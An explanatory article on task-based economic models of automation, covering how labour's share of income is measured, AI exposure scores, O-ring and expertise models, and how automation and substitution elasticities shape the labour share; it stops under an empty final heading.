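# Task-based models of jobs and whether labour's share of income survives automation if consumers pay for a human in the loop

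## What is the labour share, and what is the dispute about?

The labour share is the fraction of a country's income that goes to people for their work, as wages, salaries and benefits. The rest is the capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and firms as profit, rent and interest. Economists have argued about this split since Adam Smith and David Ricardo. Artificial intelligence has revived the argument, because if machines do most of the work, most of the income could go to their owners.

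Much of the current analysis uses task-based models, which treat a job as a bundle of tasks and let a firm give each task to a person or a machine. In these models, automation means that a machine takes over a task that a person used to do. The effect on the labour share depends partly on technology and partly on what buyers want, and economists disagree mainly about what buyers want.

### One year's income

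The economist Loukas Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, starts from the American national accounts for 2019. In rounded figures they look like this:

| Type of income, 2019 | Trillions of dollars | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits of employees | 11.4 | Labour |
| Income of unincorporated businesses | 1.6 | A mix of labour and capital |
| Corporate profits | 2.5 | Capital |
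| Rent | 0.7 | Capital |
| Interest | 0.5 | Capital |
| Other business income | 0.1 | Capital |
| Taxes on production, less subsidies | 1.5 | Neither, directly |
| Depreciation (wear on buildings, equipment and software) | 3.5 | Disputed |
| Total | 21.8 | |

Employees' pay comes to 53 per cent of the total. Excluding mixed business income and taxes, whose recipients are unclear, raises the figure to 61 per cent, which is close to the measure that Karabarbounis prefers. Excluding depreciation as well raises it to 75 per cent. The American labour share in a single year can therefore be anywhere from about half to three quarters, depending on the definition, so any claim about its level has to include the definition used.

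### Why economists dispute the measure

Self-employment causes the oldest difficulty. Karabarbounis gives the example of an Uber driver, whose earnings pay for both driving time and the use of the car. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official American series, splits such earnings by assuming that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. *Estimating the US labor share*, an article by the bureau's staff, reports that for 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987 this method credited the self-employed with more pay than their entire income, which implied that their shops and equipment earned a negative income. The article also cites Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, who attribute about a third of the decline in the official series to this assumption.

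Some researchers avoid the guess by looking only at corporations, which record wages and profits separately, but tax law distorts this measure. Some owners changed their firms' legal form to cut their tax bills, and income that had counted as pay then counted as profit. Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the decline to this change, according to *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* by Jared Bernstein, an economist who blogs as econjared.

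Whether to subtract depreciation depends on what the labour share is meant to measure. When a firm replaces a worn-out machine, the money it spends reaches neither a worker nor a shareholder as income. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, written by Richard DiSalvo and Erica York for the think tank Tax Foundation, therefore subtracts depreciation and taxes from American income in the second quarter of 2026. Employees' pay makes up 68.3 per cent of the remainder, against about 69 per cent in the late 1940s and 75 per cent in the 1970s. Karabarbounis keeps depreciation in, arguing that replacement uses up real resources and that statisticians estimate depreciation instead of observing it. The net figure seems the better guide to who receives income. But it does not support the idea of a constant share, because on DiSalvo and York's own numbers labour has lost almost seven points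 since the 1970s.

Changes in accounting rules have also lowered the measured labour share. American statisticians used to treat a firm's spending on software and research as a running cost, like electricity, but now treat it as investment. Suppose a firm sells goods for 100 dollars, pays 60 in wages and spends 10 on software. Under the old rule, the firm created 90 dollars of income and labour received 67 per cent. Under the new rule, it created 100 dollars and labour received 60 per cent, though wages are the same. As firms spend more on software, the gap between the two measures widens.

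In a 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Alex Imas, a professor at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, cited a paper by "Atkinson" as evidence that the labour share has never fallen if the accounting is held constant. He probably meant Andrew Atkeson's *Alternative Facts Regarding the Labor Share* (2020), which examined how the treatment of firms' intangible investments affects the measure. Atkeson's finding is weaker than Imas's claim. According to Gene Grossman and Ezra Oberfield's *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (2021), Atkeson counts as capital income only what corporations pay out to investors and in corporate taxes, so changes in the definition of investment cannot affect the result. On that basis, the recent labour share is low compared with the 1970s and 1980s but within its longer historical range. Dongya Koh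 and colleagues found much the same after rebuilding the series under the old software rule. Atkeson's paper and theirs both date from 2020, before the falls of the last few years.

Karabarbounis rejects leaving investment out of income when measuring the labour share. Suppose an economy produces 100 dollars, of which firms pay 60 to workers, pay 20 to shareholders and invest 20. The ordinary labour share is 60 per cent, and the share without investment is 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. If firms now pay shareholders 30 and invest 10, the share without investment drops to 67 per cent, although workers produce and earn the same as before. Investment also brings its owners future income, so ignoring it understates what capital receives. This is a good objection, and it leaves little support for the claim that the labour share has "never fallen".

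### The long-run record

For most of the twentieth century economists regarded the labour share as roughly constant. In 1939 John Maynard Keynes called its stability "a bit of a miracle". Nicholas Kaldor made it the first of his stylised facts, the broad regularities that a theory of economic growth ought to reproduce. But Robert Solow suspected in 1958 that the constancy might be an optical illusion. By the usual rule of thumb, which Patel used in the interview with Imas, labour receives about 60 per cent of income.

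The share has since drifted down. Combining six measures and several ways of calculating the trend, Karabarbounis estimates that it fell 5.4 percentage points in the United States from 1929 to 2022, or 6.9 points measured from 1946. It also fell internationally, by 5.9 points between 1980 and 2019 across 27 countries weighted by size. There is no agreed cause. Grossman and Oberfield list technology, trade with China, the market power of large firms, weaker unions and a changing workforce, and note that the published explanations, added together, would account for several times the actual decline.

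In September 2026, Eva Roytburg reported in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* that the US labour share was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the same figure in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The share fell to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs*, published on 8 December 2026.

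Two press accounts describe this series too broadly. Matt Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts its fall from a peak of 66.2 per cent in 1960 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026, but the series covers only non-farm businesses, about three quarters of the economy, not all of national income. Rebecca Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, calls it a share of GDP and compares the latest figure with 63.9 per cent in 2000, a number from a 2017 bureau page. Statisticians revise these data, so revisions may explain part of that eleven-point gap.

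The Commerce Department separately estimates that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of American income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The figure is lower than the bureau's because it counts nothing for the work of the self-employed, and because total income includes an estimate of the rent homeowners would pay for their own homes, nearly all of which counts as capital income. Including government, where pay makes up most of the income, raises the figure.

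The labour share has hit a record low in the official series, but on a net basis it has only returned to its level after the Second World War. Neither fact is much evidence about AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the latest fall largely predate AI.

### Wages, jobs and the share

The labour share can fall even when wages rise and no one loses a job. Suppose an economy of 100 workers produces 10,000 dollars' worth of goods a year and pays each worker 60 dollars. Wages total 6,000 dollars, so the labour share is 60 per cent. Better machines then double output to 20,000 dollars, and pay rises to 90 dollars. Every worker still has a job and earns 50 per cent more, but wages now total 9,000 dollars, so the labour share has fallen to 45 per cent.

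Employment can also fall while the labour share stays the same. If 20 of the workers had lost their jobs while the other 80 had their pay rise to 150 dollars, wages would total 12,000 dollars and the share would have stayed at 60 per cent. If output instead grew to a million dollars with all 100 people in work at 120 dollars each, labour would receive 1.2 per cent of income even though every worker earned twice the original wage. Workers' living standards can therefore rise even when the share is near zero, though nearly all the gains would go to owners.

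Bernstein gives the rule behind the example: the percentage change in the labour share equals pay growth minus inflation minus growth in productivity (output per hour). In the year to the third quarter of 2026, American hourly pay rose 0.7 per cent after inflation and productivity rose 2.4 per cent. That gap of 1.7 percentage points lowers a labour share in the low fifties by roughly nine tenths of a point. The calculation is approximate because the bureau uses different price indices for pay and for output. Hours worked rose slightly over the same year, and Imas told Patel that the proportion of prime-age Americans in work was the highest on record apart from 2000. So the labour share fell even though real pay rose and employment was high.

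In *Automation, New Work, and Human Expertise* (2024), David Autor derives the same pattern from a task-based model. When a machine takes over a task, wages may rise or fall, but they always grow by less than output per worker, so labour's share of income falls. The share also doesn't show how pay is divided among workers. It includes a chief executive's salary as well as a cleaner's wage, so it can hold steady while most people's pay stagnates.

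### What buyers want

Industries differ in how much of their income goes to workers. On one of Karabarbounis's two measures, workers' average share in the United States between 1987 and 2021 was 89 per cent in health care and 8 per cent in real estate. What people buy therefore matters for the labour share, even though shifts of activity between industries explain almost none of its past decline.

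Willingness to pay is the highest price a buyer would accept. Suppose a patient would pay up to 80 dollars for a diagnosis from software and up to 110 dollars for the same diagnosis from a doctor. The 30-dollar difference is the human premium, the extra amount a buyer will pay for a person's part in an otherwise identical result. The patient chooses the doctor if the doctor costs 25 dollars more than the software, but chooses the software if the doctor costs 40 dollars more, because that exceeds the premium.

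The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly buyers switch between two things when their relative price changes. Suppose a family spends equal amounts on piano lessons from a teacher and from an app, and the teacher's price doubles while the app's stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, the family cuts the teacher's hours so sharply that the teacher's share of the lesson budget falls from a half to a third. With an elasticity of 0.5, the family cuts back only a little, and the teacher's share rises to about 59 per cent. With an elasticity of exactly 1, it stays at a half. Automation tends to make human work more expensive relative to everything else, and whether the share of spending that goes to human work then rises or falls depends on whether the elasticity is below or above 1.

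Income elasticity is the percentage by which demand for a good grows when income grows by 1 per cent and prices stay the same. If a household's income rises by 10 per cent and it buys 15 per cent more restaurant meals, their income elasticity is 1.5 and they take up a larger share of its budget. Economists call such goods luxuries. If the household buys only 3 per cent more groceries, their income elasticity is 0.3 and their share of the budget shrinks.

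### The dispute

In most task-based models, the labour share falls to zero once machines can do every task more cheaply than people, because buyers then have no reason to pay a person. This assumes that buyers care only about the result. But a patient who wants to hear a diagnosis from a person is buying something a machine cannot supply, however good its diagnoses. If enough spending goes to such services, people would keep earning a substantial share of all income. Imas calls these services the relational sector and thinks this outcome is a serious possibility. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, accepts that the preference exists but expects a growing range of new machine-made goods to draw most spending away from these services, though he allows that it could go the other way. In the interview with Patel, Imas's main complaint was that nobody has yet collected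 the demand data that would settle the question.

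## How is a job broken into tasks, and what remains when most of them are automated?

How much people earn in an automated economy depends first on which tasks are left for them to do. Economists have studied work as a set of tasks since 2003, when David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used this approach to explain how computers had changed jobs. Computers took over routine tasks, such as adding up figures, that follow rules a programmer can write down. They also made people more productive at non-routine tasks, such as solving an unfamiliar problem or persuading a client. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later used this idea to build a model of the whole economy, in which new tasks for people can offset the ones lost to machines.

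Forecasts of automation change when they are based on tasks instead of whole occupations. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how easily computers could take over entire occupations. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn then allowed for the different tasks that people do under the same job title. They estimated that only 9 to 14 per cent of jobs across the OECD's mostly rich member countries were at high risk, according to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026).

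### Task lists and exposure scores

Most of this research uses O\*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor lists the tasks of each occupation. One entry for computer systems engineers is "Monitor system operation to detect potential problems." Version 30.2 has 18,796 such entries for 923 occupations. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) describes how economists have also used these lists to estimate how many jobs could move abroad or be done from home.

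An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation AI could speed up. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study led by OpenAI researchers. It counts a task as exposed if access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time the task takes without lowering quality. Human raters and GPT-4 both judged the tasks. About 15 per cent of all tasks in the American economy were exposed with a language model alone, and between 47 and 56 per cent were exposed if the raters also counted software that developers might build on top of it. About 80 per cent of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent had at least half.

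Bookkeeping shows how the procedure works. The first four tasks below come from Autor and Thompson's description of accounting clerks in *Expertise* (2025), and the last represents the problem-solving part of the job. The hours and ratings are invented. A task scores 1 if a general AI assistant would halve the time it takes, a half if the firm would need extra software or a connection to its own systems to do so, and 0 if AI would not halve the time.

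| Task | Hours a week | What AI would need | Score | Hours × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record transactions | 12 | Extra software | 0.5 | 6 |
| Reconcile bank statements | 8 | Extra software | 0.5 | 4 |
| Compile tables and graphs | 8 | General assistant | 1 | 8 |
| Identify discrepancies | 4 | General assistant | 1 | 4 |
| Settle unusual cases with suppliers and managers | 8 | Not exposed | 0 | 0 |
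| Total | 40 | | | 22 |

The clerk's exposure is 22 out of 40, or 55 per cent. This does not mean that software will do 55 per cent of the job. If the firm bought all the necessary software and every exposed task took half as long, the 32 hours spent on those tasks each week would shrink to 16, and the clerk would still have 24 hours of work a week.

The half point for extra software is a convention. Giving that software no credit would lower the clerk's exposure to 30 per cent, and giving it full credit would raise it to 80 per cent. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, re-rated every O\*NET task with seven newer AI models and found that this choice matters more than any disagreement about what AI can do. Their main index counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores when extra software got half credit, but more when it got none.

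### What the scores miss

Studies published in 2026 still use the 2023 scores, although these describe the AI of early 2023. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, describe an attempt by Yin and colleagues to repeat the procedure with three newer models. The average exposure differed 3.6-fold between the models, so the result depends heavily on which one does the rating. The Department of Labor has also added, dropped and re-rated tasks on its lists in twelve updates since 2023, but it still has no separate category for people who prepare data for training AI models.

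Newer scores may also agree with the old ones mostly because language models can't do physical work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 between its own measure and the 2023 scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Among tasks that don't depend on physical work, the correlation falls to between 0.38 and 0.43. The two measures often disagree about office work, the part that matters most for current AI.

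A simple count of tasks ignores how long each one takes. The bookkeeper's five scores average 60 per cent if each task counts equally, but 55 per cent if tasks are weighted by hours. Mouchel and colleagues account for time by estimating hours from O\*NET's surveys of how often workers do each task. But hours are a poor guide to value. A firm might employ the bookkeeper mainly for the eight hours spent on unusual cases, because a mistake there could make it lose a supplier.

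No standard score measures whether customers care who does a task. O\*NET asks workers how often they talk to people face to face, and Mouchel and colleagues give the answers to their AI raters. But a parking attendant may talk to customers all day without any of them wanting to pay extra for it. Lund and colleagues describe a survey in which Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 workers which of 844 tasks they would like AI to take over. That survey doesn't measure customers' preferences, which Imas's argument depends on.

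Morgan Frank, Yong-Yeol Ahn and Esteban Moro found that no single score predicts unemployment risk well, but that five combined explain about 30 per cent of the variation between occupations. Even so, a score doesn't show whether a worker with fewer tasks will earn more, earn less or lose the job.

### When one bad task spoils the product

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 per cent. The economist Joshua Gans replied in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this is one possibility. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents might spend the time on strategy, or there might be less work and fewer lawyers.

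Gans had already worked out the optimistic case with Avi Goldfarb in *O-Ring Automation* (2026), which builds on a 1993 model by Michael Kremer. Kremer named the model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product needs several steps, and its value is the quality of all the steps multiplied together. For example, a dinner with raw chicken is worth nothing, however good the sauce is.

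Gans and Goldfarb apply this to one worker with a fixed number of hours. Suppose a bookkeeper has five equally important tasks and spends 8 of 40 hours on each. Each task starts with a quality of 1, and its quality rises in proportion to the time spent on it. Output is the product of the five qualities, which is 1. If software takes over two tasks and does them as well as the bookkeeper did, the bookkeeper can spend 13.3 hours on each of the other three. Their quality rises to 1.67, and output rises to 1.67 × 1.67 × 1.67, or about 4.6.

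| Tasks done by software | Hours for each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 1.67 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | none | none | 1 |

The bookkeeper becomes more productive because software has taken over part of the job, and Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Output can rise even if the software is fairly bad. Let *n* be the number of tasks, *k* the number that software does, and θ the software's quality relative to the worker's original quality. Output rises if θ is greater than ((*n* − *k*)/*n*) raised to the power (*n* − *k*)/*k*. If software does two of five tasks, the threshold is 0.46, so software that does those tasks half as well as the bookkeeper did still raises output.

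The table also shows why the last tasks are the hardest to automate. To match a bookkeeper who spends the whole week on one task, software would need a quality of 5. But automating that task would save the firm a whole salary, so it might accept a worse result.

This model's weak point is its assumption that quality keeps rising with time spent on a task. Spending 20 hours instead of 8 on reconciling a bank statement does not make the result two and a half times as good. If extra time adds nothing, output in the table stays at 1 and the firm needs fewer hours of work. The focus mechanism is more plausible for open-ended tasks, such as planning a legal strategy or negotiating a contract, than for tasks with a definite end.

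Gans and Goldfarb conclude that, if the model's assumptions hold, adding up exposure scores task by task overstates job losses. They also find that a firm may automate nothing for a long time and then automate several tasks at once, because automating one task changes the return to automating the next.

### Demand and the number of tasks

Higher output per worker doesn't guarantee more jobs. Suppose 100 bookkeepers each become twice as productive and their firms cut prices by half. If customers then buy 50 per cent more bookkeeping, the firms need only 75 bookkeepers. If customers buy three times as much, they need 150. Imas and a co-author make this point in the blog post *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, which works through the Gans and Goldfarb model. Employment grows if the price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per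 cent) is above 1, and shrinks if it is below 1.

The post adds that jobs with few tasks are at greater risk. Suppose automating one task costs 10 million dollars. If the workers have 19 other tasks, the firm still has to employ them, but if it is their only remaining task, the firm can save their entire wages and so has a much stronger reason to invest. Imas and the co-author therefore worry more about America's roughly 3 million truck drivers than about management consultants, though consultants have higher exposure scores. A long-haul driver mostly drives, whereas a consultant analyses data, builds presentations, advises clients and coordinates teams. Companies such as Aurora Innovation already run driverless trucks on some routes.

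Few occupations are as narrow as truck driving. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) sorted about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 broad types and found that one type takes more than half the working time in only 2 per cent of occupations. The share of workers in such occupations could be larger, because a single occupation can employ millions of people.

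Having many tasks may only delay the loss of a job. A reader commented under Imas's post that other firms could gradually automate 19 of a job's 20 tasks, and then replacing the worker would suddenly become profitable. Wages would rise until shortly before the job disappeared. This is a fair reading of the model, and it means that rising wages in an exposed occupation are weak evidence that the occupation is safe.

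### Hard tasks and easy tasks

The focus mechanism is the same whichever tasks the software takes, but Autor and the MIT researcher Neil Thompson think it matters a great deal which tasks those are. Their 2024 paper, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, compares a crossing guard, who typically earns $36,370 a year, with an air traffic controller, who earns $137,380. Both prevent collisions, but almost anyone can do the crossing guard's work.

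One model ranks tasks by the expertise they require. A worker can do only tasks at or below their own level, and must do every task in the job that has not been automated. Automating the easiest tasks makes the remaining work harder on average, so fewer people qualify for it and pay rises. Automating the hardest tasks allows more people to qualify, so employment grows and pay falls.

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and kept counting, stocking and weighing. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and their hourly pay after inflation rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million,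 and their hourly pay after inflation fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

These figures also matter for the labour share, which depends on total pay. If hours per clerk stayed the same, total pay for accounting clerks was about 5 per cent lower in 2018 than in 1980, even though their hourly pay rose. Total pay for inventory clerks more than doubled, although their hourly pay fell.

Autor and Thompson compared American task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 across 303 occupations. They measured expertise by the words in each description, treating rare words confined to one field, such as engineering terms, as a sign of specialised work. In occupations that lost expert tasks, pay fell relative to other occupations and employment rose. The reverse happened in occupations that lost inexpert tasks.

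There are two reasons for caution. First, Autor and Thompson assume that demand for each occupation's work is quite sensitive to its price, and they concede that accounting clerks may have become fewer because firms had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Second, according to Lund and colleagues, Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey studied hundreds of millions of more recent job advertisements in 39 countries and found stagnating wages and job losses only where automation lowered the expertise a job required. The model predicts the stagnating wages but not the job losses. Perhaps less expert workers need years to move into the easier jobs, or employers are cutting posts faster than newcomers can fill them.

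In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI. They expect AI to make some elite occupations harder to enter and others easier, which could widen some pay gaps and narrow others.

### Workers in the same job

Autor and Thompson rank everyone on a single scale, so a more expert worker can always do a less expert worker's tasks. Lukas Freund and Lukas Mann instead assume that each worker is better at some tasks than at others. In their model, automation shifts working time towards the tasks that remain.

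Two lawyers might each spend half their time on documents and half on clients. The first does 120 dollars' worth of work an hour on documents and 80 on clients, and the second does the reverse, so both average 100 dollars an hour. They have the same exposure score, but if software takes over the documents, the first lawyer's work is worth 80 dollars an hour and the second's 120, before counting any gain from the software itself.

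Freund and Mann estimate workers' skills at different tasks from the wages and job changes in a survey that began following young Americans in 1979. For example, someone who earns a lot as a software engineer but little as an economist is probably better at coding than at writing. They then simulate what happens if language models automate the tasks with the highest 2023 exposure scores, mostly information processing in office jobs. Workers who chose those jobs because they were good at processing information leave and take large pay cuts. Colleagues who are better with customers or at coordinating others stay and earn more. The people who gain most are those who enter these occupations after automation because they no longer need the skill they lacked.

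Average pay in the most exposed occupations therefore rises in the simulation even though many of the original workers lose. Official pay statistics mostly report averages by occupation, so they would make these effects of AI easy to miss. The size of the gains is less certain. Freund and Mann hold the price of each occupation's work fixed, but if many people move into a newly accessible office job, the extra supply should lower the price of that work. Their results also depend on the ageing 2023 scores.

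### When firms redraw the job

Gans and Goldfarb, Autor and Thompson, and Freund and Mann mostly start from a fixed bundle of tasks, but firms can change the bundle. Suppose software takes over a junior lawyer's document review. The firm could move the junior's remaining tasks to a senior lawyer and stop hiring juniors, or it could have juniors check the software. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that protecting a bundle can save the senior job while eliminating the junior one. The senior's pay would not fall, and a study of seniors alone would miss the job losses.

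The order of tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats a job as a sequence of steps. If AI does steps two, three and four, a person only has to check the result once, after step four, whereas if it does steps two, four and six, a person has to check each one separately. The paper's data fit this account, since AI tends to take over neighbouring steps and does less in jobs where the steps it could do are scattered.

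Automating the first few tasks in a job may add little to output, even when the tasks are adjacent. *Workflows and Automation* points out that people learn from doing related tasks. An accountant who types in invoices may spot fraud more easily, and so would keep typing some of them even if software could do it. Once software can also look for fraud, the accountant no longer has a reason to type invoices, and the firm can automate both tasks. Small early gains are therefore a poor guide to later ones.

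### How many tasks AI can do now

Records of actual use show much less automation than the exposure scores suggest is possible. Mouchel and colleagues matched O\*NET tasks to Anthropic's data on what people do with its Claude models and found significant work use for only 7.6 per cent of them. This is a low estimate because it leaves out other companies' AI tools and rarer uses of Claude, and because Anthropic's method gives a zero to any task that the 2023 scores rated as unexposed.

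Tests of finished work show faster change. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to an acceptable standard. Lund and colleagues note that when the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3 per cent, about twice the figure for its predecessor, Claude Opus 5.5.

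The index measures whole projects, so one bad part can ruin an otherwise good result, as in Kremer's model. Suppose a project has ten parts that can fail independently. To complete 2.5 per cent of projects, an agent has to get each part right about 69 per cent of the time, and to complete 41.3 per cent, about 92 per cent of the time. A fairly steady improvement on single tasks can therefore look like a sudden jump in the number of whole jobs that AI can do.

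The Remote Labor Index covers only work that people can deliver over the internet, so it can't be used to assess tasks like waiting tables or teaching a class. Its scores are based on the finished product, so they don't reflect whether a client would rather deal with a person.

### Why firms may stop short of full automation

Even when AI can do a task, a firm may find it cheaper to leave part of it to people. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that this is because accuracy is expensive. AI models improve with more data and computing power, but each improvement costs more than the last, so getting from good to nearly perfect can cost many times as much as getting to good.

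Suppose a firm pays people $60,000 a year to check receipts. It can build software that handles 80, 95 or 100 per cent of them, at the hypothetical annual costs below.

| Receipts checked by software | Cost of software | Pay for checking the rest | Total for one firm | Total per firm if 10 firms share the software | Total per firm if 100 firms share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
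| 80 per cent | 12,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 | 13,200 | 12,120 |
| 95 per cent | 30,000 | 3,000 | 33,000 | 6,000 | 3,300 |
| All | 90,000 | 0 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 900 |

One firm alone does best with software that handles 80 per cent. Ten firms that share the cost do best with software that handles 95 per cent, and a hundred do best with no human checkers.

The result depends on the cost of accuracy rising steeply. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, instead model a firm choosing between a person and an AI system that each have a fixed cost, including the cost of likely errors. The firm gives the whole task to whichever is cheaper, unless a rule requires some human involvement.

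Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting goods, in 263 occupations. They surveyed 3,778 workers and experts on how accurately each task must be done. A firm acting alone would save money by automating only about 11 per cent of these tasks, measured by wages, and most of the saving would come from partial automation. The researchers conclude that people and AI will often share tasks in the long run, not just during a transition.

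That conclusion is doubtful for language models, because millions of customers already share the cost of building them. When Li and colleagues assume that one system serves every firm, the share of wages worth automating rises sharply, and most firms that adopt the system leave only a small part of the task to people. Each firm still has to pay to connect a model to its own records and check its output for mistakes, but those costs will probably fall as developers build better tools.

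## What happens to labour's share as machines take over more tasks?

To find labour's share of income, economists have to add up every firm's choices between people and machines. Many do this with Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, which treats the economy as one very large job containing every task that anyone does for pay.

### The automation frontier

Suppose the economy has 100 tasks, ranked from the easiest to automate to the hardest. People can do all of them, but machines can do only those below a point in the ranking called the automation frontier.

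For tasks below the frontier, firms use whichever is cheaper, machines or workers, so they may automate less than the technology allows. If a machine rents for 30 dollars an hour and does the work of two people, it replaces an hour of human work for 15 dollars. A firm that pays its workers 25 dollars an hour will use the machine, but if wages were 12 dollars, it would keep the workers.

Better AI moves the frontier up the ranking, which affects workers in two opposite ways. The displacement effect is that people do a smaller range of tasks, so a smaller share of all spending goes to their work. The productivity effect is that machines do the automated tasks more cheaply, so the economy produces more and demand for the remaining human tasks grows.

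New tasks for people can also appear, which is called the reinstatement effect, but it has to be large to undo a loss. If people do 60 of the 100 tasks and machines take over 10, the economy needs 25 new human tasks to bring the human fraction back to 60 per cent (75 out of 125). Ten would be enough only if each new task replaced one that a machine does. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to government budgets in the European Union. It doesn't model new tasks separately, but treats a move of the frontier as the net change after counting them.

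### When every task gets the same share of spending

In the simplest version of the model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. If the price of a task halves, buyers use twice as much of it and spend the same amount on it. Each of the 100 tasks always receives 1 per cent of spending, so the labour share equals the fraction of tasks that people do.

Suppose that fraction falls from 60 to 50 per cent, and output was 100 before the change. Whether wages rise depends on how much output grows:

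| Growth in output | Output | Labour share | Total wages | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 per cent | 50 | −17 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 110 | 50 per cent | 55 | −8 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 120 | 50 per cent | 60 | None |
| 30 per cent | 130 | 50 per cent | 65 | +8 per cent |

If labour's share of income falls from 60 to 50 per cent, wages rise only if output grows by more than 20 per cent, because 60 divided by 50 is 1.2. The required growth increases as fewer human tasks remain. Output must grow by 25 per cent to offset a fall in the share from 50 to 40 per cent, and it must double to offset a fall from 20 to 10 per cent.

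How much output grows depends largely on the supply of machines. Suppose a machine initially does a task for a little less than a third of what a person costs. If firms can rent as many machines as they like at that price, moving the frontier from 40 to 50 tasks raises output by 51 per cent and wages by 26 per cent. If firms have only the machines they already own, they spread those machines over more tasks, and output rises by only 10 per cent while wages fall by 8 per cent. The labour share falls to 50 per cent in both cases.

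Bastani and colleagues find the same split using EU figures. In their main scenario, machines take over 5 per cent of tasks in private firms and 2.5 per cent in public services, and each newly automated task initially saves a fifth of its cost. Output grows by 12 per cent. Wages rise if capital is freely available at a fixed price, and fall if the capital stock is fixed. Free availability is a reasonable assumption for one small country that can borrow abroad, but much less reasonable for the whole world over a few years, because the machines have to be built.

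### When machines get cheap but some tasks stay human

Many tasks are poor substitutes for one another. A hospital that gets its scans analysed for almost nothing still needs nurses, because more scans can't replace nursing. The elasticity of substitution between such tasks is below 1, so cheaper machines can raise the labour share.

Suppose people and machines each do half the tasks, every task costs the same, and the elasticity is 0.5. The labour share is 50 per cent. If the price of machine work then falls to a quarter of the price of human work, buyers use twice as much machine work relative to human work, so they spend half as much on machine work as on human work. The labour share rises to 67 per cent, although people do no more tasks than before.

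This is a version of Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. He expected city budgets to keep rising because schools and hospitals had little room to become more productive.

The gain lasts only if enough tasks stay human. With an elasticity of 0.5, the labour share depends on both the number of human tasks and the price of machine work:

| Tasks that people do | Machine work costs the same as human work | Machine work costs a quarter as much | Machine work costs a hundredth as much |
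|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 18 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 2 per cent | 9 per cent |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Falling machine prices raise labour's share, while the automation of more tasks lowers it. The two effects can roughly cancel out, so a century of automation is compatible with a fairly steady labour share. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that an economy can grow at a steady pace under these two forces if its tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

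The same reasoning applies to capital and labour as a whole. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with Patel, that capital accumulation by the rich makes incomes diverge only if capital and labour are gross substitutes, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1. Thomas Piketty argued that they have been. But past estimates of this elasticity come from an economy in which some tasks still needed people, so they are a poor guide to one in which none do.

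### Why the share goes to zero at full automation

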